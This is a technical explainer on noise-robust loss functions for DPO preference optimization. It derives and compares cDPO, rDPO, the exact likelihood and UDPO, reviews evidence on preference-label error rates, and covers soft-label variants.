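# Noise-robust loss functions for preference optimization

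## Preference labels, the DPO loss and the ways a label can be wrong

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons. One or more models write two responses to the same prompt, and a labeller, who may be a person or another AI model, picks the better one. The two responses and the label make up a preference pair. Developers train on thousands or hundreds of thousands of these pairs to make a model more helpful, safer, or better at a task such as summarizing. Some of the labels are wrong, and a noise-robust loss function is a training objective modified to reduce the damage they do.

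Many of these losses assume that every label has the same chance of being flipped. But labellers also make mistakes in common. If most of them favour long answers, they will repeatedly choose a long, muddled answer over a short, correct one. A loss designed for random flips may do nothing to correct these shared errors.

### From a comparison to a loss

The usual statistical model of a comparison is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward, a number standing for its quality, and assumes that

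P(A beats B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 3 wins 95%.

The older training recipe fits a separate reward model to the labels and then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high-reward responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, keeps the same goal: a model that earns high reward without straying far from a frozen starting copy of itself, the reference policy. A constant β sets the price of straying. This problem has an exact solution, in which the best model π gives a response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(reward(y)/β), where π₀ is the reference policy.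 Turned around, the equation gives the reward in terms of the model:

reward(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

The normalizing factor Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Write W for the response that the observed label (the label in the dataset) names as the winner, and L for the loser. The difference in reward is then the margin,

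d = β [log(π(W)/π₀(W)) − log(π(L)/π₀(L))].

A positive margin d means the model's ranking of the two responses matches the label. Under Bradley-Terry, the observed label has probability σ(d), and the DPO loss on the pair is the negative log of that probability, −log σ(d).

How hard a single pair pushes the model follows from the slope of this loss. The derivative of σ(d) is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so the derivative of −log σ(d) is −(1 − σ(d)). The reference policy is frozen and adds nothing to the gradient, which leaves

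gradient = −β (1 − σ(d)) [∇ log π(W) − ∇ log π(L)].

The bracket sets the direction of the update, which makes W more likely and L less likely. The factor 1 − σ(d) is the gradient weight, which depends on how much the model already agrees with the label.

| Margin d | Probability of the observed label, σ(d) | DPO loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
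| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |

At the start of training, the model equals its reference policy, so every margin d is 0 and every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5, whether its label is right or wrong. As the model learns the correct rankings, mislabeled pairs get more weight than correctly labeled ones. Suppose the model ranks 100 pairs correctly, each by a margin of 4, but 10 of the labels are backwards. The 90 correctly labeled pairs have d = 4 and a combined weight of about 1.6. The 10 mislabeled pairs have d = −4 and a combined weight of 9.8, so 10% of the pairs account for 86% of the total weight.

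Rafailov and colleagues chose this weighting so that the pairs the model still ranks wrongly would count most, and they found that the language model could degenerate without it. The weighting is sensible when labels are clean, but Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *ROPO* that it becomes risky when labels can be wrong, because a label that the model confidently contradicts may well be wrong. A pair that the model has yet to learn and a pair with a reversed label both produce a large negative margin, and the DPO loss can't distinguish them because it depends only on the margin.

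### Four things that go by the name of noise

Some labels that researchers call noisy are not errors. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers choose partly by chance, so if two summaries of a forum post are both decent and one has a reward 0.4 higher, labellers will still pick the other one 40% of the time. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) counts those picks of the lower-reward summary as noisy, because it defines a noisy label as any label that disagrees with the ranking of a gold-standard reward model. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) treats the same picks as true preferences and adds errors on top. This second convention suits DPO better because the DPO loss already allows for the randomness. Given enough labels on a pair, the loss is lowest where σ(d) equals the share of labellers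 who choose W. Under this convention, the clean label is the one that would be in the dataset without the error under study. The random variation in labellers' choices is independent from one pair to the next.

A labeller who means to click on the left-hand response and clicks on the right-hand one produces a random flip. In the model that Chowdhury and colleagues use, every clean label has the same probability ε, the flip rate, of ending up reversed. If a share p of clean labels favours response A, the observed share is

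(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this comes to 0.74. The preference looks weaker than it is, but the same response remains favored as long as ε is below one half, and more data will make it clearer which response that is. These errors are also independent.

Tired or hurried labellers make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. A labeller comparing two 900-word answers on tax law that differ in a single clause may be close to guessing, but will rarely prefer gibberish to a good answer. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore let the flip rate vary with the pair. They predict it from the length of the responses, how improbable the text is under the language model (long or convoluted answers are harder to judge), and the size of the reward gap. These flips are correlated in the limited sense that they concentrate on the same pairs, so three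 labellers may all be guessing about the tax question. If their guesses are independent and right more often than not, asking more people still helps. On pairs where the flip rate exceeds one half, the majority is usually wrong, and asking more people makes a wrong majority more likely.

Shared bias is the clearest case of correlated error. Labellers who all like long answers with headings will choose one over a two-sentence answer that gives the correct dose of a medicine, and they will repeat this kind of error across many pairs. AI labellers can behave the same way. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested then-current models on 23 answers containing a list, padding each answer with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time.

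Annotators may not all share a bias of this sort. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a manual study of pairs on which annotators disagreed, notes the known overall preference for long responses but finds that individuals often disagree about how long an answer should be. An annotator who chooses the shorter response because they prefer brevity has not mislabeled the pair. Annotators also disagreed about formatting, taste and refusals.

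Shared bias also reverses the gradient weighting. Once a model has learned the labellers' preference for length, the biased labels agree with it and get small weights. A pair where a careful labeller chose the short, correct answer now gets a large weight, 0.95 at d = −3. The labels themselves don't show that this pair is the correctly labelled one.

### What the figure of 20 to 40 percent measures

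Papers on robust preference optimization often open by stating that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy. The range comes from Gao and colleagues, who compiled a table of rates from earlier work. Liang and colleagues repeat it with seven references, but these are the paper by Gao and colleagues and work by the six research groups in that table, so the apparent consensus is largely based on one compilation.

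The table's only entry for human labellers is 19 to 37% on MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chat models. Gao and colleagues describe this as the share of noisy preferences among crowd workers. Its source, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, reports that two human labellers agreed on 81% of comparisons when both named a winner, and on 63% when ties counted as answers. Subtracting these from 100 gives 19 and 37, which are disagreement rates; the paper gives no error rate. The labellers were 58 people, mostly graduate students, chosen as more skilled than the average crowd worker. The upper figure also includes cases where one person declared a tie and the other picked a side, which does not reverse a preference.

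The other entries in the table are also disagreement rates. The entry for AI labellers on MT-bench, 15 to 34%, is how often GPT-4 disagreed with humans, given that it agreed with them 85% of the time without ties and 66% with ties. The entries for reward models, between 21 and 37%, are how often a model's choice differs from a human's, so they include both the model's errors and the labeller's.

The rate at which labellers disagree can overstate or understate how often they are wrong. Two labellers who start from the same clean label and flip it independently at rate ε will disagree at a rate of 2ε(1 − ε), so 19% disagreement corresponds to a flip rate of about 11%. But the same 19% would appear with no flips if every pair had a Bradley-Terry probability of 0.89. Labellers who share a bias can also make the same errors and never disagree.

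### Recent measurements

Agreement between people varies considerably with the task and the answer options. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of close to 80% on a sample of 300 prompts, compared with 60 to 75% elsewhere. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four options. All three agreed on 39% of samples and all three differed on 8%, so two annotators picked at random agreed about 57% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

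Much higher agreement figures exist, but interpreting them requires knowing what data the developers discarded. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for its dataset of 40,000 pairs. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1. The developers collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those were far apart, so the 0.89 measures agreement only among the labels they kept.

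Having the same person label a pair twice excludes disagreement caused by differences in taste between people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten participants and 75 pairs, leaving three days between the two labels. Participants favoured the same response again in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% for pairs first marked "much better" and 59% for pairs first marked "slightly better". Content-dependent flips and Bradley-Terry randomness could explain this pattern equally well, since both make close pairs less stable. With so few pairs, the gap could also be due to chance.

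In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty participants compared AI responses and then justified their choices, but on some trials the justification page showed the response they had rejected instead. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many participants were not strongly committed to their choices and that asking labellers to explain themselves is a weak check, although it does not prove that the original choices were wrong. The same participants matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, only 56% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. Wu compares this with the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators that the dataset's creators had reported.

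Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, find that unstable answers lean in particular directions, so they matter more than they would if they scattered evenly. In their analysis of two datasets of human ratings, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. They also warn against grouping together people who have no preference, people who misread the question and people who really disagree, since only the last group's answers are worth modelling.

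AI labellers disagree less. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared models on BeaverTails, a dataset of safety judgments, and found that any two conflicted on 10 to 20% of samples. Models trained on similar data may agree because they are right or because they share a bias, so a low rate of disagreement doesn't show that their labels are correct.

Two other studies come closer to counting wrong labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that a trained classifier gives a low probability. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a collection of preferences from online forums. Nobody checked the flagged labels by hand, so a high share may only mean that the labels are hard to predict.

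*RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a trained model disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. DPO on the altered data produced a higher win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the DPO-trained model's response) than DPO on the original data. If this means that most of the reversals were corrections, at least one in eight HH-RLHF labels was wrong. The inference is loose because a judge with the same preferences as the model that disagreed with the labels would favour training on the altered data even if the original labels were right.

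The low figure for UltraFeedback may be too low. GPT-4 rated the responses in that dataset, and Wu reports that a scoring bug went unnoticed for months after release, until someone inspected the data by hand. The corrected ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Pan and colleagues may have used a corrected copy. Even so, Cleanlab looks for labels that are inconsistent with the rest, so it is poorly suited to finding one mistake repeated across half a dataset.

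## Conservative DPO and robust DPO, which assume one flip rate

Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) both assume that preference labels are flipped at random at a single rate ε below one half. Compared with ordinary DPO, cDPO makes a model less confident and rDPO makes it more confident. A third loss, the exact likelihood of the flipped labels, predates both and reappeared in 2026 under a new name.

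### Three losses from one noise model

Suppose the model gives the response W a probability σ(d) of being the clean winner. The dataset can name W as the winner in two ways: W won and no flip occurred, or L won and a flip did. The probability of the observed label is therefore

(1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d).

The usual statistical recipe is to minimize the negative log of this probability:

exact likelihood loss = −log[(1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d)].

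*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) credits this likelihood to a 1988 paper by Copas on logistic regression with misclassified data.

Eric Mitchell, one of the developers of DPO, proposed cDPO in a short note in 2023. It takes the logs first and averages afterwards:

cDPO loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d).

This is label smoothing, a standard technique in classification. It trains the model to predict W with probability 1 − ε instead of 1. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the cDPO loss is never less than the loss from the exact likelihood. This follows from Jensen's inequality: because −log is convex, its value at an average is never greater than the average of its values. The two losses are equal at d = 0, where both are 0.693, and the gap grows as the model becomes more confident. With ε = 0.1, the exact loss at d = 4 is 0.12 and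 the cDPO loss is 0.42.

Chowdhury and colleagues built rDPO to meet a different requirement: averaged over the random flips, the loss should equal the DPO loss on the clean label. Write ℓ(d) for the DPO loss −log σ(d), so that ℓ(−d) is the loss on the same pair with its label reversed. Then

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

The proof takes a few lines. Let d be the margin measured with the clean label. With probability 1 − ε the dataset contains that label, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d). With probability ε it contains the reverse, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(−d) − εℓ(d). Weighting each by its probability and adding gives

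[(1 − ε)² − ε²]ℓ(d) + [ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)]ℓ(−d).

The second bracket is zero and the first equals 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves ℓ(d), the clean DPO loss.

This argument does not depend on the form of ℓ. Chowdhury and colleagues apply the same correction to the hinge loss, to the squared loss of the IPO method, and to the training of separate reward models. They also extend it to rankings of more than two responses.

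A small identity makes the difference between cDPO and rDPO easier to see. Since σ(−d) = σ(d)e^(−d), it follows that ℓ(−d) = ℓ(d) + d. Substituting this into both formulas gives

cDPO loss = ℓ(d) + εd

rDPO loss = ℓ(d) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]d.

The cDPO and rDPO losses each equal the DPO loss plus a term linear in the margin. With an assumed flip rate of ε = 0.1, cDPO adds 0.1 to the loss for every unit of margin, while rDPO subtracts 0.125.

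### How hard a pair pushes the model

The gradient weights follow directly. For DPO the weight is 1 − σ(d). cDPO subtracts ε from it, and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). The exact likelihood has the weight

(1 − 2ε)σ(d)σ(−d) / [(1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d)].

At ε = 0.1 these formulas give:

| Model's probability for the observed label, σ(d) | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.982 (d = 4) | 0.018 | −0.082 | 0.143 | 0.016 |
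| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.025 | 0.40 |
| 0.018 (d = −4) | 0.982 | 0.882 | 1.107 | 0.124 |

Only the exact likelihood strongly reduces the weight of a label that contradicts the model's prediction. cDPO subtracts 0.1 from every weight, so a contradictory label with a weight of 0.98 under DPO still has a weight of 0.88. rDPO gives that label more weight than DPO does.

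The middle row describes the start of training, when every margin is 0. All four losses then give every pair the same weight, so their first updates point in the same direction and differ only in size. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient, cancel most of that difference. The choice of loss begins to matter once the margins spread out.

rDPO makes the wrong labels push harder than they do under DPO, but it adds more to the total push from the correct labels because there are more of them. In the earlier example, a model ranks 100 pairs correctly by a margin of 4, with 90 labels correct and 10 backwards. If the pairs are similar enough for their pushes to add up, the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones under DPO by 9.8 to 1.6, and the margin shrinks. Under rDPO, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones by 12.9 to 11.1. The difference of 1.8 equals the push that DPO would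 get from 100 correct labels.

The exact likelihood also nearly balances the two forces, but they are much smaller, at 1.4 and 1.2. Under cDPO, both groups push the margin down. The correct labels do so because the model is already more than 90% confident in them, which makes their weight negative.

rDPO therefore gets its average right by cancelling large opposing pushes. In this example, one flipped label changes a pair's contribution from +0.143 to −1.107. With few similar pairs, the cancellation is unreliable.

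### What the losses learn from many labels

Suppose many people label the same pair. Without errors, 90% of them would choose response A. With a flip rate of ε = 0.1, the observed share choosing A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

DPO fits what it sees, so it settles at σ(d) = 0.82. To find where cDPO settles, set the push from the labels for A equal to the push from the labels for B:

0.82 × (1 − σ(d) − 0.1) = 0.18 × (σ(d) − 0.1).

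The solution is σ(d) = 0.756. In general, cDPO's solution is ε + (1 − 2ε) times the observed share. Label flips change the clean preference by the same formula, so they have already moved 0.90 to 0.82, and cDPO applies the formula a second time. rDPO inverts the formula and recovers the clean preference, (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.90. The exact likelihood loss is also lowest at 0.90, because its prediction for the observed labels is then 0.82.

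All four losses favour A, because neither flips at a rate below one half nor cDPO's additional pull toward 50% reverses a preference. When a model can fit each comparison, random flips change its confidence in the comparisons it has seen, but not which response it prefers. Confidence matters because DPO's reward differences determine how far the policy moves from the reference. A DPO model trained on these noisy labels gives A a margin of 1.5 over B, compared with 2.2 for clean labels.

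Flipped labels can change the ranking of responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose that four answers to one question have true rewards of 5 for A, 4.4 for B, 2.2 for C and 0 for D, and that labellers compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. At ε = 0.1, DPO shrinks large gaps more than small ones. It fits a gap of 2.1 between A and D instead of 5, and gaps of 1.5 between B and C and between C and D instead of 2.2 each. B therefore ends up 3.0 above D and ranks ahead of A, although A is the better answer. cDPO makes the same mistake, while rDPO and the exact likelihood recover the true gaps and rank A first. Correcting for flips can therefore matter even when every direct comparison comes out right.

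The same arithmetic applies when the errors are not random. Suppose 80% of labellers choose a long, muddled answer over a short, correct one because they all prefer longer answers. With ε set to 0.1, the statistically correct losses, rDPO and the exact likelihood, attribute some of the 20% disagreement to random flips and raise the preference for the muddled answer to 0.875, which slightly worsens the error. cDPO lowers the preference to 0.74, which helps a little, but only because cDPO is overly cautious. None of these losses can reverse the preference, because correcting for a flip rate below one half never moves a preference across 50%.

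The exact likelihood also downweights correct labels from a minority of labellers, because it cannot distinguish them from random flips. Once a model has learned the labellers' preference for length, it gives a low probability to a careful labeller's choice of a short, correct answer. At d = −3, the exact likelihood with ε = 0.1 gives that label a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.95 under DPO.

### What the losses do with one label per pair

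Most datasets have a single label for most pairs, so a loss can average over flips only across pairs. It therefore matters how each loss would treat a single pair if the model could fit that pair independently of the others.

cDPO stops at a finite margin. Its weight reaches zero when σ(d) = 1 − ε, which is the margin

d = log((1 − ε)/ε).

This is 2.2 for ε = 0.1, 1.4 for ε = 0.2 and 0.4 for ε = 0.4. Beyond that point, the weight is negative and reduces the margin.

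DPO never stops pushing the margin up, but its weight shrinks quickly and is about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. The weight in rDPO never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.1, once the model is confident, each additional unit of margin lowers the loss by about 0.125, so the loss becomes negative and keeps falling without limit.

*DPO Trainer*, the manual page for Hugging Face's widely used training library, notes that DPO typically widens the margin by making the losing response less likely rather than making the winning one more likely. A log probability has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the losing response's probability and widening the margin indefinitely.

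If a model is flexible enough to fit every pair separately, the rDPO loss is lowest when the model agrees with every observed label, including the wrong ones, by an infinite margin. The proof of unbiasedness doesn't rule this out because it compares the noisy and clean losses for a model fixed in advance, whereas a trained model depends on which labels were flipped.

cDPO would fit the wrong labels too, but only up to a confidence of 1 − ε. This is a real advantage when a small dataset and repeated passes make memorization likely. The price is that it holds the correct labels to the same ceiling. The exact likelihood has no ceiling and eventually approaches certainty, but it is slow to turn around a pair that the model firmly ranks the other way. The model can avoid memorizing flips if it learns rules that apply to many pairs, since it then can't satisfy the wrong labels without giving up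 the more numerous correct ones. Stopping the training early also helps.

### What the theorem for rDPO guarantees

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model trained with rDPO can fall short. It applies to a log-linear policy, in which the log probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalizing constant. For a language model, this amounts to freezing everything except the last layer. Let k be the number of trainable weights and n the number of preference pairs. With high probability, the error in the estimated weights is at most of the order of

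[1/(γβ(1 − 2ε))] · √(k/n).

The constant γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of margins the model could produce. When the model is nearly certain, the slope is close to zero, and a label provides little information about the margin's exact size. The slope is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4, so the bound is 14 times looser if margins can reach 4 than if they stay near 0.

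A second result uses this to show that the trained policy's average reward falls short of the optimal policy's by at most the same expression times √κ, up to a constant. κ compares the features that a policy might use with the features that vary in the reference policy's responses. If the reference policy never writes in verse, its response pairs can't show how much labellers like verse, however many there are, and κ is infinite. The theorem therefore requires the reference policy to cover every direction in the feature space, and the simple form of the bound requires the sampled pairs to do so too.

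The noise enters only through the factor 1/(1 − 2ε). The number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows with its square:

| Flip rate ε | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 25 times |

To match 10,000 clean pairs, a developer would need about 28,000 pairs at a flip rate of 0.2, and 250,000 at 0.4. Other losses also need more pairs when labels are noisy, because no loss can add information to the data. When two responses are evenly matched, a label with flip rate ε provides (1 − 2ε)² times as much statistical information about the margin as a clean label does.

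The theorem assumes that labellers follow Bradley-Terry, that flips are independent with a single rate, that the developer knows this rate, and that the model's weights stay within a fixed range. The last assumption rules out the runaway margins described above. For neural networks in general, the bound on the estimated weights contains a term that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so it doesn't guarantee that a fully fine-tuned language model approaches the right answer. The theorem also gives only an upper bound for rDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues give a matching bound for DPO only on clean labels, so any evidence that rDPO beats DPO on noisy labels has to come from experiments.

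### UDPO, the exact likelihood under another name

Chowdhury and colleagues wrote down the exact likelihood before introducing rDPO, but set it aside because it is biased. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) arrive at effectively the same loss and call it unbiased DPO (UDPO).

They begin with the model that DPO would learn from noisy labels, whose probabilities are the flipped ones. They work out how its margins depend on the margins of a model trained on clean labels, and substitute this relation into the DPO loss, so that minimizing the loss on noisy data yields the clean model directly. With a = ε/(1 − ε), the result is

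UDPO loss = −log[(e^d + a)/(e^d + 1)].

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − ε gives (1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d), the probability inside the exact likelihood. The two losses differ by the constant log(1 − ε), which doesn't affect the gradient, so the last column of the table of weights also applies to UDPO.

The two groups can call the same loss biased and unbiased because they mean different things. For Chowdhury and colleagues, a loss is unbiased if its average value under random flips equals the clean loss, which is true of rDPO but not of the exact likelihood. Wang and colleagues care whether the loss is lowest at the right model. Both losses met this criterion in the example with many labels, where they recovered 0.90. This second property matters more to a developer who wants a good model, and rDPO's unbiased loss is only one way to get it.

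The rDPO loss is the DPO loss plus a linear term, so it is also convex and has no lower bound. The UDPO loss instead levels off at large positive and large negative margins. Its gradient weight is greatest at d = ½ log a, where it equals (1 − √a)/(1 + √a). For ε = 0.1, the maximum weight is 0.5, at a margin of about −1.1. Under UDPO, a pair has little effect when the model strongly disagrees with its label. This protects the model from wrong labels but also makes it slow to correct its own confident mistakes.

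The maximum weight shrinks as the assumed flip rate rises, to 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 0.10 at ε = 0.4. Wang and colleagues offer a variant, α-UDPO, that multiplies the loss by a constant so that the maximum is always 1 and the learning rate does not need retuning. The multiplier is 2 at ε = 0.1 and almost 10 at ε = 0.4. It changes the size of the updates but not where the loss is lowest.

Wang and colleagues also claim that UDPO tolerates an assumed flip rate that is too high, which they call downward compatibility, and that cDPO and rDPO do not. They prove that UDPO's loss still has the correct optimum as long as the assumed rate is at least the true one. The proof relies on the assumption that the clean preference probability is always 1. If every labeller would choose A in the absence of errors, the correct optimum is certainty, and overcorrecting also leads to certainty. Their synthetic test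 uses the same assumption, since they repeatedly sample noisy labels for one pair with a fixed correct answer. A model trained with an assumed rate of 0.4 learns that answer whether the true rate is 0.2 or 0.4.

The claim fails under Bradley-Terry when labellers have real differences of opinion. If 90% of labellers prefer A and the true flip rate is 0.1, assuming a rate of 0.2 drives the model to certainty about A. Overestimating the flip rate is still safer with UDPO than with rDPO, because UDPO's loss has a lower bound. The paper relies on the same assumption when it suggests that one sufficiently high setting can also handle flip rates that vary between pairs.

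### Setting the flip rate

The effect of a wrong setting is easy to calculate for the same example, with a clean preference of 0.90, a true flip rate of 0.1 and an observed share of 0.82. These are the probabilities at which each loss settles:

| Assumed flip rate | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood or UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
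| 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | no minimum | 1 |

Assuming too low a flip rate leaves part of the error uncorrected, but rDPO and the exact likelihood still do better than DPO. Assuming too high a rate makes them overconfident. Once the observed share of labels favoring one response exceeds one minus the assumed rate, no finite margin minimizes either loss, and the rDPO loss falls without bound as the margin grows. Overestimating the rate therefore does more harm than underestimating it, so a cautious developer should choose a low value.

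In a simulation by Luo and colleagues, correcting for flips that didn't exist made estimates less accurate. They generated preferences from a linear model with known weights and measured each method's error relative to the size of those weights. With no flips, the error was 0.162 for DPO, 0.311 for the exact likelihood and 0.445 for rDPO. This order fits the shapes of the losses, since rDPO rewards excess confidence most strongly.

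Finding the right rate is harder. Chowdhury and colleagues treat ε as known in their theorem and propose choosing it by cross-validation in practice. On HH-RLHF, where the true rate is unknown, they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. But the held-out labels have errors too. If these errors are random, the model with the best clean accuracy still tends to score highest on the noisy labels, but by a smaller margin. At a flip rate of 0.4, a five-point difference in clean accuracy shrinks to one point. If the errors come from a shared bias, models with the same bias have an advantage.

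Held-out DPO loss is a worse guide than accuracy. Given enough data, the model that best predicts noisy labels is the one that settles at 0.82, so a developer who relied on this loss would make no correction. A small validation set with carefully checked labels would avoid both problems.

Published noise figures are a poor substitute for such a test, because the 20 to 40% that Liang and colleagues and others cite are mostly disagreement rates, not flip rates. Setting the flip rate in rDPO to 0.4 would leave no finite optimum for any pair on which more than 60% of labellers agree.

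A developer could also mix in pairs with an obvious answer and count how often labellers get them wrong. This only measures the flip rate on easy pairs, and labellers probably make more mistakes on hard ones.

The labels alone give only weak evidence about the flip rate ε. An observed share of 0.82 could come from a clean preference of 0.90 with 10% flips, or from a clean preference of 0.82 with none. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs pairs on which the clean preference is nearly certain. If labellers contradict the obvious answer on those pairs 10% of the time, ε is about 0.1. This works only if the flip rate is the same for every pair.

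Training libraries offer both losses, but the setting names can be misleading. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a `label_smoothing` argument that takes a value between 0 and 0.5. Setting it alone produced cDPO. Also choosing the loss type `robust` produced rDPO, with the same argument as its flip rate. The two losses push the model's confidence in opposite directions, so a value chosen for one is not a sensible default for the other.

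The current manual for the same library no longer mentions cDPO. It describes `label_smoothing` only for rDPO and for an unrelated method called EXO. It gives 0.1 as the typical value for rDPO, citing the rDPO paper. In that paper, 0.1 was the best of the four values tried on HH-RLHF, which is weak evidence for using it on other datasets.

`DPOLoss` in torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, also has a `label_smoothing` argument. Its source code multiplies −log σ(d) by one minus this value and −log σ(−d) by the value itself, then adds the two, which gives cDPO. EasyDeL, another training library, lists `robust` among its loss types and describes label smoothing as a guard against overconfidence. That description fits cDPO well, but the same number has the opposite effect in rDPO.

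The flip rate ε defaults to 0 in all three libraries. At ε = 0, the formulas for cDPO, rDPO and the exact likelihood all reduce to ordinary DPO, so a developer who selects the `robust` loss without setting ε trains with no correction.

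## Soft labels, target margins and offsets

cDPO and rDPO use one flip rate for the whole dataset, so they treat a narrow preference and an overwhelming one alike. Many datasets contain finer information. Several people may have voted on each pair, an annotator may have rated one response "significantly better", or an AI judge may have given it a probability of 70%. Some losses use these grades to set how far apart two responses should end up, or how hard a pair pushes the model. This limits the damage from unreliable labels on close pairs, but it gives the most influence to errors that labellers make with confidence.

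### Replacing the label with a probability

Let q be the probability that response A is better than response B, and let d be the model's margin for A over B. Soft-label DPO weights the loss for each possible label by its probability:

soft-label loss = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d).

The gradient weight is q − σ(d). It is positive while the model gives A a probability below q, and negative once the model goes past q. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(d) = q, which is the margin

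d = log(q/(1 − q)).

The target margin, log(q/(1 − q)), is 0 for q = 0.5, 0.85 for q = 0.7 and 2.94 for q = 0.95. If q is 1 − ε for the observed winner of every pair, the loss is cDPO. Developers can use cDPO when they can roughly estimate the fraction of wrong labels, ε, but don't know which labels are wrong.

The simplest estimate of q is the share of votes for A, but this is crude when only a few people vote. If 80% of people would choose A, three voters will all choose it 51% of the time, giving q = 1, which has no finite target margin. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, Furuta and colleagues (2024) instead showed both responses to an AI judge and used the probabilities it gave to the answers "(1)" and "(2)". They averaged over both orders because judges tend to favour a position. A developer can also query a judge repeatedly, or pass the difference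 between two reward-model scores through σ.

The loss is linear in q, so errors in q that average to zero over similar pairs don't move the minimum. A single hard label has an extreme error of this kind, since it records a true probability of 0.7 as either 1 or 0. An accurate q removes this sampling noise.

Errors in the soft labels that don't average out distort the margin directly. Random flips among the votes shrink the margins under soft-label DPO just as they do under DPO. For a known flip rate ε, Furuta and colleagues suggest multiplying the vote share by 1 − ε and adding ε times the remainder. Observed votes already include the flips, so applying this adjustment to them counts the flips twice, as cDPO does. Correcting for the flips requires the inverse adjustment, as in rDPO.

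### Geometric averaging

Furuta and colleagues also propose a different use of q. They replace the winner's probability in the DPO loss with the weighted geometric average π(A)^q · π(B)^(1−q), and the loser's with π(A)^(1−q) · π(B)^q, for both the trained model and the reference policy. After taking logs, all that remains is a factor on the margin:

geometric DPO loss = −log σ((2q − 1)d).

Here A is the response that q favours. The gradient weight is (2q − 1)[1 − σ((2q − 1)d)]. At d = 0 this equals q − 0.5, exactly the weight under soft-label DPO, so with the same β the two methods start out identically. They separate as the margins grow:

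| Margin d | Soft-label, q = 0.7 | Geometric, q = 0.7 | Soft-label, q = 0.95 | Geometric, q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | −0.28 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

Soft-label DPO reduces the margin once it exceeds the target. Geometric DPO keeps widening the margin without limit, even at q = 0.7, though more slowly. It uses q to set how much each pair counts, so the model's probabilities don't have to match q.

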